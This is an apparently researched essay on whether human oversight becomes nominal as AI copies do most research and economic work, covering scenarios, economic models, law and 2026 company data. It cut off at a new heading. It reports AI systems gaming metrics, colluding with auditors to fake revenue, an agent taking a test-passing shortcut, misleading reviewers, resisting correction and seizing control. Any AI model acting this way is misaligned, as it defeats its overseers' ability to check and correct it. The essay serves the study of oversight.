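# Whether human oversight becomes nominal when AI copies do most economic and research work

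## The claim and its premises

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people examine what AI systems produce or do and have the authority to approve it, stop it or send it back. Examples include an engineer reading AI-written code before it goes live and a manager signing off a purchase that an AI system has proposed. Since about 2019, several writers on AI safety have argued that this oversight could become nominal. In their scenario, many fast copies of AI systems take over most research, engineering and business work, and people keep the right to approve or stop it but can no longer tell good work from bad.

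The claim is that human oversight changes from real to nominal once AI copies do most economic and research work. Oversight is *real* when a fault in the work would probably change the overseer's decision in time to matter. It is *nominal* when a person has the authority to approve or stop the work but would approve it whether or not it was faulty.

### Agents, copies and reward

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, without a person directing each step. This differs from a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one. An agent told to "find out why the payment page fails and repair it" opens files, runs programs, reads the error messages and chooses each step based on what it finds. The person who gave the instruction sees the result, but can learn what the agent did along the way only by reading the log.

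The agent runs on a trained model, which is a very large file of numbers called weights. Loading the file onto one set of chips creates one running instance, or *copy*, and a company with enough chips can run thousands at once. A new copy needs no hiring or schooling. Any improvement or defect in the weights reaches every copy immediately.

Models acquire much of their skill through training by reward. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, gives a simplified account in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*. The system tries a task, at first more or less at random, gets information about how well it did, and adjusts itself to make whatever worked more likely. After enough rounds it is good at the task, though nobody knows much about how it does it. The score that drives the adjustment is the *reward*. A program can supply it by counting points in a game or checking that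 code runs, but a human judge often has to score scientific advice or a business plan, and can reward only what he or she notices. If the system writes software that is meant to speed up a website but instead falsifies the measured loading time, a judge who looks only at the measurement will train the system to falsify.

In a system that keeps learning from its work, human review therefore keeps bad work from going out and supplies part of the training signal for the next version.

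### Cotra's scenario

The best-known detailed story of how review fails on both counts is Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, imagined a company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex. She assumed, first, that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can. Her second assumption was that training by reward on a very wide range of tasks, with human judgement at its centre, is enough to produce a model that can advance science by itself. Her third was that Magma takes only basic and obvious safety measures. She adopted the first and third to see what would happen without special precautions, not because she believed them.

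The story begins in the laboratory, where Alex learns first to predict what comes next in large bodies of data, then to imitate what people do at a computer. Then it learns by reward on tasks ranging from mathematical puzzles and games to software and business advice. When it misbehaves, Magma's researchers change the training until the misbehaviour stops, and eventually no safety test they can set up finds any more. Engineers can still easily switch Alex off or go back to an older version. Their judgement is already fallible, but a person can look at a piece of Alex's work and form a view of it.

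Magma then deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies. It has enough hardware because training such a model means running it for a huge number of subjective years, and the same chips can then run many copies at once. The copies develop computer chips, robots and AI training software, and each can read thousands of pages or write hundreds of lines of code in a few minutes. Magma keeps training Alex on the results, with rewards now based on measures such as the efficiency of the chips the copies design, whether experiments support their hypotheses, and how much money they make for Magma in a day.

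The copies' work also lets Magma run more copies. Better chips allow more of them on the same budget, and profits pay for more hardware. Copies that do machine-learning research make every copy cheaper to run and better at thinking. Cotra writes that the data centre soon holds something like a civilisation, running ahead of the human one. People send in instructions and rewards, and the copies send out software, chip designs, orders for synthetic DNA, financial transactions and emails.

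At this point Magma's researchers can no longer follow what is happening. Cotra compares them to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened from then until 2022. They can't judge a particular decision, such as how many widgets a factory in Tulsa should make this quarter, so they give rewards based on whether profits are going up or people seem to be better off, which they can still see. Alex keeps learning, but these rewards carry very little information about any single piece of work.

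The comparison with the film combines two difficulties. The film runs too fast, which a slower projector would fix, but a viewer from 1700 also has no idea of electricity or genes and would need years of schooling to understand a scene in a semiconductor plant at any speed. The comparison is also unfair to Magma in one respect, because its researchers can ask the copies questions. How much that helps depends on whether the answers are honest and whether a person could tell. Cotra was pessimistic about this, arguing that training would teach Alex to say what its judges want to hear wherever that earns more reward than the truth.

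She also argued that the copies would eventually seize control, but the loss of understanding comes earlier in her scenario and doesn't require them to plan a takeover.

Cotra called the exact scenario very unlikely. She thought it more probable that progress would be slower, that different models would specialise in different work, and that companies would improve their systems over many years of use, with no sharp line between laboratory and deployment. She expected her main conclusions to hold in that case too. That is less obvious for the loss of understanding than for the rest of her argument, because slower change gives people time to learn. She made an important exception for the case where many models nearly as capable as Alex already existed. She thought these models might supervise Alex better than people could, but that making this work would be far from straightforward.

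### Christiano's two stories and *AI 2027*

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already explained why rewards would come to depend on crude signs. Trial and error works much better for goals that people can measure over a short time than for goals they cannot. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to increase wealth on paper than effective control over resources. Machine learning widens this gap. At first people notice when a measure no longer serves its purpose and fix it, but eventually the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning. The second half of the essay describes a different danger, in which systems seek influence and behave well in training because that helps them get it. Christiano pictures leaders in this scenario who discover that "despite their nominal authority" they do not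 control what their institutions do. A military commander might give an order and find it ignored.

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes the process across a whole economy. AI systems design factories, manage investments and procure weapons. People can no longer assess a factory design, so they judge by results, such as whether the shareholders get their money and the widgets sell. The first failures are easy to recognise. One factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when there was no actual revenue. People respond sensibly by adding sensors, penalising frauds that later corrections expose, and auditing the auditors. Eventually they do not understand the checking systems either. Chief executives mostly decide how to delegate, and AI assistants supply the talking points that let them sound as if they understand the business. When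 somebody raises an alarm, some AI auditors find no problem, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always find one but cannot demonstrate it in a way people would understand. For a time people could still shut all the systems down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

This story is harder to dismiss than Magma's because the people in it are careful, more so than Christiano thought real people were likely to be. Alignment is also harder in the story, and the outcome worse, than he expected; he placed it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He had in mind about three years between a world that is "kind of weird" and one that has changed beyond recognition. He wrote that a much slower transition would be significantly less frightening, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

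*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, gives more figures for the gap between people and AI copies than Cotra or Christiano did. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it builds successive models and uses them mainly to speed up its own AI research.

| Month in the scenario | Copies at work | Position of the human staff |
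|---|---|---|
| March and April 2027 | 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed | People need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one, and can monitor only a small minority of its output |
| June 2027 | 250,000 copies of Agent-3 | Most staff cannot usefully contribute; the best researchers work in shifts to keep up |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed | A year passes each week among the copies, and people "can barely follow along" |

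In April, OpenBrain has an older model, Agent-2, supervise Agent-3. This keeps the human monitors' workload manageable but widens the gap in ability between supervisor and supervised. By September, the staff's relationship to the AI systems is roughly that of OpenBrain's board of directors to the company. This comparison is milder than Cotra's film, because boards use budgets, appointments and outside auditors to exercise some control over work their members could not do themselves. If boards govern well, that is some reason to resist the pessimistic reading of September 2027, though a board also has months between decisions and deals with managers who think at the same speed as its members.

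In March the copies supply as much coding labour as 1.5 million top programmers working at ordinary speed, yet OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is only four times as fast, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding. Findings therefore grow much more slowly than code, and someone who needs to follow only the findings has far less to read than someone who must read the code.

At publication, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. They graded their own predictions in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Their *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) then moved their forecasts slightly earlier.

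These four accounts are not independent of one another. Cotra credits Christiano with influencing her views on alignment more than anyone else. All four are also stories, so they can show how the parts of the argument might fit together, but they don't establish that each part is true.

### The argument in six premises

Without its characters and dates, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI does most of the work. Agents carry out most research, engineering and business tasks.
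2. Human attention does not grow with output. *Coverage*, the share of AI output that a person examines, therefore falls.
3. Those who do review check less well and understand less. The *catch rate*, the chance that a person who examines faulty work notices the fault, falls as well.
4. Delegated review does not restore human judgement. AI systems check the work of AI systems, and the people who see only summaries or selected cases are not in a position to judge it.
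5. Organisations will not slow down to the speed of review.
6. Formal authority without informed review cannot correct much.

The effects of the first three premises multiply. If people examine a random one in fifty items and notice half the faults in them, they find one fault in a hundred. Premise 3 matters more than the stories suggest. An inspector who tests one part in a thousand can have real oversight of a production line if she can recognise a bad part and halt the line, because a bad batch will turn up in her sample. Low coverage makes oversight nominal only when rare faults matter a great deal or when the inspector can no longer recognise faults. Premises 4 and 5 rule out the two obvious remedies, getting help and waiting. If the first five premises hold, oversight is already nominal. The sixth explains why that matters, since people have less need to catch faults beforehand if they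 can correct them afterwards.

Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 are empirical, though the first can't be tested without a specific measure. Forecasts from the *AI 2027* team include a strict one for programming, the "Automated Coder", defined as an AI that the leading AI company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to give up one or the other. A company can have AI write nearly all of its code and still not meet that standard. Premise 2 is partly a matter of arithmetic, because each reviewer has a fixed number of hours in a day. But companies can hire more reviewers, and how much of the output needs human review is an open question.

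Premise 3 concerns psychology and skill. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gave one reason to expect skill to decline: people who deploy AI systems now often have to understand the domain quite well, but companies may come to automate that understanding too. Premise 5 concerns economics and politics. When Rob Wiblin interviewed Cotra in October 2025, he summarised the AI companies' strategy as redirecting resources to alignment and security when the danger comes. No company had committed to redirecting a specific amount of its AI labour, and he thought competitive pressure might be irresistible when the danger came.

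The fourth premise is partly conceptual, because experiments can establish whether AI reviewers catch faults but not whether a person who acts on an AI reviewer's summary is exercising judgement. A patient who takes a drug on a doctor's advice has not assessed the pharmacology, but few people would call her consent empty if she had good grounds to trust the doctor. Much of the dispute over delegated review is about what would count as good grounds for trusting an AI reviewer.

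The core of premise 6 is close to a definition. A decision that comes out the same whether or not the work is faulty can remove the fault only by luck. The rest of the premise is empirical and concerns blunt measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which someone can do without understanding anything that happens inside it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano argued that even this option would disappear if people delegated all their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees". He argued that people would have built a collective more powerful than themselves, with no other workforce to fall back on, and that almost everyone doing anything in the world would not want the change reversed.

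### With and without misaligned AI

Christiano's last point assumes that AI workers want different things from the people they work for. An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. The claim about oversight has two versions, only one of which depends on AI systems being misaligned.

Cotra's analogy, retold by Karnofsky, helps to separate them. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, using interviews and work trials that the child devises. Some applicants are saints who want to help, some are sycophants who want to please the child in the short run, and some are schemers who want the money. Cotra used the analogy to show how hard it would be for the child to tell them apart. If the child happens to hire a saint, the company may prosper, but the child's signature on the annual accounts will be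 no more of a check on the adult than it would be under a schemer.

In the version without misaligned AI, volume, speed and unfamiliarity are enough to make oversight nominal, however well-meaning the agents are. The consequences are less clear. Honest mistakes would go through, and so would instructions that people would have withdrawn if they had understood the effects. Karnofsky adds that obedient systems could be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as an authoritarian government's, and writers on gradual disempowerment regard the slow loss of human influence as a catastrophe in itself. But Karnofsky also grants that his case for expecting misalignment is far from conclusive. Ordinary training might produce systems that act as people would want if they knew everything the AI knows. Nominal oversight might then do little harm for a long time, although people who had lost the ability to check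 would have no good way to know that.

In the version with misaligned AI, the systems under review have a reason to mislead the reviewer. Premises 1, 2 and 5 are unchanged, but the other three become more threatening. Human reviewers face work designed to pass inspection, an AI reviewer may be another copy with the same weights and aims, and the systems may resist correction. A reviewer who finds nearly every accidental bug may therefore find far fewer of the planted ones.

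Actual systems may not fit neatly into either of the two versions. Christiano saw no clear line between a measure that has broken down and a system that was never pursuing the measure. His 2021 story is a borderline case. Its AI systems do what their training rewarded, which was ensuring that nobody ever has trouble to report, and for years that looks exactly like preventing trouble.

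## What separates real oversight from nominal oversight

Signed approvals look the same whether or not the signer would have caught a fault. Telling real oversight from nominal oversight requires knowing what the overseer would have decided if the work had been faulty. For most items nobody ever finds this out, but it can be estimated.

### The counterfactual test

Suppose a reviewer must approve each change to a program before it goes live, and she has a chance *h* of stopping a faulty change and a chance *f* of stopping a sound one. The difference, *h* − *f*, measures how much her decision depends on whether the change is faulty. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who approves everything. It is also 0 for a reviewer who decides by coin toss. He stops half of the faulty changes, but the changes he approves contain as large a share of faults as before.

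Oversight is nominal if the difference is close to zero, and real if the difference is large and the refusal comes in time. If the reviewer acts on every fault she notices, *h* equals coverage multiplied by the catch rate, because an item that nobody opens goes through by default.

Ordinary records do not reveal *h*. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), which analyzes review in patent offices, courts and scientific journals, points out that institutions respond only to the errors their reviewers detect. If the number of detected errors falls from forty a month to ten, the work may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking.

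To get the missing figure, someone other than the reviewer plants faults in a known number of items, mixes them with the ordinary work and counts how many the reviewer stops. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 code changes contain planted faults. If the reviewer stops 40 of the 50, *h* is about 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. If she also sends back 19 of the other 950, *f* is at most about 2%, since some of those 19 may contain real faults. A colleague who stops only 3 of the 50 has almost no effect on what goes live, even though her signature has the same legal weight. The tester must withdraw the planted faults before they do any damage.

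A test with planted faults measures only how well reviewers find faults of that kind. Engineers who plant bugs they know therefore learn little about whether reviewers would catch faults that people don't recognise, which are the main worry with AI-produced work. Reviewers who know about the test may also look harder than usual, so their score is probably closer to their best performance than to their average. The test also has to include the decision to approve the work, so that a reviewer who notices the fault but signs anyway because the launch is tomorrow is counted as failing.

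### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how someone can keep the right to decide (*formal authority*) but lose effective control over the decision (*real authority*). Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board that they barely control.

The model has a principal, such as a chief executive, and a subordinate. They can carry out one of several projects. The projects look identical at first, and a few are bad enough that neither person would choose blindly. The principal's favourite would bring her a profit of *B*. The subordinate has a favourite too, perhaps because it helps his career or is less trouble. If his favourite goes ahead, her expected profit is α*B*, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his interests agree with hers. By making an effort, she gains a probability *E* of learning what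 every project is worth; if she fails, she learns nothing. His effort works the same way, with probability *e*.

The subordinate, if informed, proposes his favourite. The principal can always overrule him. When she is informed she chooses her own favourite, but when she is not she accepts his proposal, because α*B* is better than doing nothing and better than a blind choice. Her expected payoff is therefore

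*E* · *B* + (1 − *E*) · *e* · α*B* − the cost of her effort.

The subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) · *e*, although he never has the right to decide. When he proposes a project that is not the principal's favourite, she overrules him with probability *E*, so *E* corresponds to *h* in the counterfactual test. An uninformed principal is a nominal overseer, and in this model she is behaving sensibly.

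She has less reason to check a better subordinate, because she makes an effort to learn only until the cost of a little more effort reaches (1 − α*e*)*B*. That limit is 75% of *B* with a mediocre subordinate, for whom α and *e* are both 0.5, and 28% with a capable and well-disposed one, for whom α is 0.8 and *e* is 0.9.

Overload has a similar effect. If the principal supervises several subordinates, each hour she spends on one makes the next hour harder to spare. Suppose her attention is fixed and is enough to keep her informed about one subordinate half the time. With ten, she is informed about each 5% of the time. The capable subordinate's chance of holding real authority rises from 45% to about 86%. Her expected profit per project falls from 0.86*B* to 0.73*B*, but she now has ten projects. Oversight has become close to nominal even though nobody in this example has made a mistake or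 broken a rule.

Aghion and Tirole went further and showed that the best-run firm in their model is always overloaded, because subordinates work harder when they know the principal is too busy to interfere. That reason applies to AI copies only if they also work less hard when they expect people to overrule them, but the gain from having ten projects applies either way. Urgency also shifts real authority to subordinates. The sooner a product will be obsolete, the less time the principal spends investigating, and if α is high enough she approves without looking at all.

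Naito cites research on patent examiners that provides some evidence for the effect of time pressure. Examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were on average less likely to be valid.

How far the model applies to AI depends mostly on α. The principal is right to accept proposals blindly only because she can expect to gain from them, and if she expected to lose, she would do better to refuse everything. A sensible principal would therefore rubber-stamp a misaligned AI system's proposals only if she overestimated α. In the model she knows α from the start, but for AI systems its value is in dispute.

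The model also exaggerates how helpless an uninformed principal is. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole considered a variant in which one of the plausible projects would harm the principal and the subordinate can prove which one it is. She can then refuse to sign until he proves that his proposal is not the harmful one. This gives her some protection even though she knows nothing herself, provided she can verify the proof.

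### What an overseer needs

Planted errors can show that oversight has failed without showing why. Lists of conditions help with the diagnosis. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, proposed that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has four things:

- *Causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores her decisions by default.
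- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what her intervention would lead to. She does not need to know everything.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Someone whose mind has wandered after hours of watching uneventful driverless cars cannot.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk. A personnel manager who must both hire the best candidates and correct unfair rankings may have mixed intentions.

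Losing any one of the four can reduce *h* − *f* to zero, however much she has of the others. Sterz and colleagues also argued that the first three together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 paper for interface designers, adopts the same four conditions and adds that satisfying work makes the right intentions more likely.

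In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society listed four elements of oversight for AI agents: knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour and timely intervention. They treated intervention as dependent on the other three, but found that the builders of the agents they had observed tended to provide it while neglecting knowledge and observation. A button that asks for confirmation is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done. Five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. A user checking how they reached the answer would have had to read every message.

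Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory whose scientists were testing AI agents. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead it used a single fly, whose speed happened to be close to the group's. The answer fell within the permitted margin, so the test marked it correct. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they went through the procedure. A reviewer who checks only the numbers can catch wrong numbers but has only nominal oversight of the method. That reviewer would have approved this analysis, and would approve the next one done the same way, when the chosen fly might be unusual.

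The European Union's AI Act makes conditions like these law. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The table compares Article 14 with the two published lists.

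| What the overseer needs | Sterz and colleagues | Passi and Singh | Article 14: the overseer must be able to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to change what happens | Causal power | Control, intervention | Disregard, override or reverse an output; decide not to use the system; bring it to a safe halt |
| Enough knowledge | Epistemic access | Knowledge, observation | Understand the system's abilities and limits; watch for anomalies; interpret its output correctly |
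| Command of her own attention | Self-control | Not on the list | Remain aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much |
| The wish to do the job well | Fitting intentions | Not on the list | No direct equivalent |

The measures apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and Sterz and colleagues expected that courts would have to decide what counts as effective. The article doesn't specify how many faults an overseer should catch or how to measure this, so a company could supply the manuals, the training and the stop button and still employ an overseer who catches nothing. The article also covers only high-risk systems, and much of the research and engineering that AI copies would do falls outside that category.

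The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed them to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system (*The National Law Review*, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force," July 2026).

### Policies that rely on a person in the loop

Many governments had adopted or proposed such rules before the AI Act. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, a restriction an agency can get round by having an official sign each decision. Fourteen stressed that officials were free to depart from the algorithm's advice. Seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", without defining the term precisely.

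Green concluded from earlier experiments and field studies that people could not reliably do what any of these policies expected of them. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overruled programs that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, but typically for the worse, detaining people whom the program had recommended for release and treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

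The judges' example shows why counting refusals is not enough to define real oversight. A high rate of overruling shows that an official has power and uses it, but not whether *h* is larger than *f*. European and British data protection authorities had advised that if officials agree with an algorithm too often, their decisions should count as fully automated, but an official can meet that standard by overruling at random.

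Green found a related confusion in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the program as long as they used their own discretion, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have given the same one without the score. Green observed that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it needs a better safeguard than discretion. The court asked whether the program changed the judge's decision, but oversight depends on whether the judge would have noticed a wrong score.

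The evidence is mixed. Green cites a study in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Most of the tools in the survey made predictions about people, and a judge can't tell at the hearing that a risk score is wrong, whereas an engineer can test code by running it. Green's pessimism therefore applies best to AI work whose quality becomes clear only later, such as a business strategy or the choice of a research programme.

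Green's second objection was that ineffective oversight is worse than useless, because it reassures the public about tools that agencies should not be using. He proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to submit it for public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. Planted-error tests could provide such evidence.

### The person who takes the blame

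Nominal oversight also affects who is held responsible for a failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators' other readings suggested there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and most said little about the control room's design or the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Soon after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested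 that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving.

Operators do not always get the blame. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer was blamed. Elish thought this was partly because the news came out only after months of inquiry, and partly because the machine's display had indicated to the technicians that no dose had been delivered. She was writing more about public perceptions than legal liability, and a few well-known accidents cannot show how common the pattern is.

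Under Sterz and colleagues' account of moral responsibility, a person in a moral crumple zone has little or no responsibility, because she lacked the knowledge or the power that responsibility requires. Such people may sense this. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants with one. Organisations have a reason to keep a nominal overseer even when they know that she catches nothing, because they can blame her. The presence of a named, accountable person is therefore weak evidence that oversight is real.

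### Four hard cases

An auditor who opens one file in a hundred will probably miss a single disastrous file, but she can still have real oversight of the whole collection. If one file in twenty has the same fault, she will almost certainly find it by opening a hundred files. She also needs the power to act on the whole collection, because correcting only the files she has opened would leave about 99% of the faults in place.

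A minister signs a regulation on drinking water that her officials have drafted. She would have noticed a clause that broke an election promise, but she would not have noticed the wrong limit for lead. Her own oversight is real for the aims of the regulation and nominal for the chemistry. Testing oversight of the chemistry means finding out whether any scientist or lawyer in the ministry would have stopped the wrong figure before it became law. The minister may be leaving details to others deliberately. Aghion and Tirole distinguish such forbearance, in which a superior lets small matters pass and steps in on important ones, from rubber-stamping. That distinction applies only if she can tell which matters are important without relying on her officials for that as well.

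A reviewer who has approved everything for a year because everything was good has the same record as a colleague who never reads anything, and a regulator who counted refusals would condemn both. The counterfactual test separates them, since she would have stopped a bad item and he would not. A record with no refusals can even be a sign of strong oversight. Aghion and Tirole warned that the number of overrulings understates a superior's authority when subordinates hold back proposals they expect her to refuse. A year of good work may also have made the reviewer careless, as often happens to people who watch reliable machines. Her record would not show when that happened, but planting errors among the items she reviews would.

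The last case is a person with a working stop button and no information. She can still oversee gross faults, such as smoke from the machine. For everything else she can only leave the button alone, which is nominal oversight, or press it on a guess, which stops sound work as often as faulty work. With misleading information she may stop sound work more often than faulty work, which puts *h* − *f* below zero. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, had real power over the pumps and used it against the one system still protecting the reactor. The overseer could do better by reversing the default, so that the machine stops unless someone shows her evidence that it is safe. This helps only if she can judge the evidence and her employer will tolerate the stoppages.

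### A matter of degree

No value of *h* − *f* separates nominal from real oversight. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and call an overseer effective when she is effective enough for her situation, without specifying how much is enough. A reviewer who stops a third of the faults may be adequate for a web page that anyone can correct later, but that rate would be alarming for the controls of a chemical plant.

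A single overseer also has different scores for different kinds of fault. Suppose she catches 90% of simple faults, which make up 95% of the total, and 60% of subtle and dangerous ones, which make up the other 5%. Overall she catches 88.5%. If AI-produced work then becomes so unfamiliar that she catches none of the subtle faults, her oversight of the faults that matter most has become nominal, but her overall score falls only to 85.5%.

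## How much AI output there is for each person who could check it

Even a reviewer who recognises every fault she sees can't catch faults in work she never opens. How much work goes unchecked depends on how much AI systems produce and how many hours people have to check it. The best evidence on both comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers that published figures about their own work in 2026.

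### AI's share of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until early 2025, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote only a few percent of the company's code. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80% of the code that engineers merged into the company's shared code, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic gave higher figures in an October securities filing, described in Infobae's "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September" (2026). Claude made over 90% of code contributions in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. The two reports may count code differently, which could explain part of the jump from 8 to 45 times.

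Productivity has probably risen much less. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with very little value.

The number of lines matters for oversight even if many of them are worthless, because a reviewer has to look at code to find that out. Suppose that in 2024 engineers could review all of their colleagues' changes by each reading for an hour a day. At the same reading speed, eight times as much code would take each engineer eight hours a day, and 45 times as much would take 45 hours. In the second case, an engineer who spent an entire eight-hour day reviewing code would still have to skip more than four-fifths of their share.

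The share of code also overstates how much AI decides. If an engineer works out a change in detail and has Claude type it, the code still counts as Claude's. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, therefore estimates how much of the company's AI research and development is led by AI. Claude led 26% of it in August, up from under 1% in February. None of the work was fully autonomous, and people supervised the part that Claude led. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so even this measure of delegation depends largely on AI judgement. The forecaster Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, though that is a long extrapolation from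 a few months of data.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures running time instead. Before June 2026, all the coding agents in the company's research organisation together ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. An agent can do much more or much less in eight hours than a person, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

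The average also hides large differences between researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If output is roughly proportional to computing use, the researcher at the 90th percentile has about ten times as much to check as the median researcher in the same number of hours.

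OpenAI's staff still steer the work closely. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This is evidence against the first premise, that AI does most of the work, but it is encouraging for oversight, because a researcher who corrects an agent mid-task has presumably looked at what it was doing. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. People set the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

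Anthropic tested how well Claude makes some of these judgements. Its staff collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed several models the work so far and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So people at Anthropic were still contributing judgement that the models could not replace, at least in the spring of 2026.

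### From more code to faster research

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, provided an outside check on these accounts. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, they estimated that Anthropic had improved its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

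The estimate is fragile. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also cannot repeat the analysis, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Across the field, public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*.

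If METR is roughly right, code per engineer has grown far more than the pace of research, much as *AI 2027* imagined. People following the models' capabilities have to keep up with about twice the earlier pace, while people reading the code face 45 times the earlier volume. This is somewhat reassuring for executives and regulators, who mostly need the findings, but much less so if the danger is in the code, as it would be if an agent had introduced a flaw into the program that trains the next model.

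How extra work turns into progress is disputed. In March 2026, the median respondent among 130 Anthropic research staff estimated that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the boost it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes both claims. It doubts that the staff were really four times as productive, and guesses that progress would double if everyone worked about five times as fast. If that guess is right, METR's later estimate makes the staff's answer look less exaggerated than it did in the spring.

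In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August 2026 report that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Outside the AI companies

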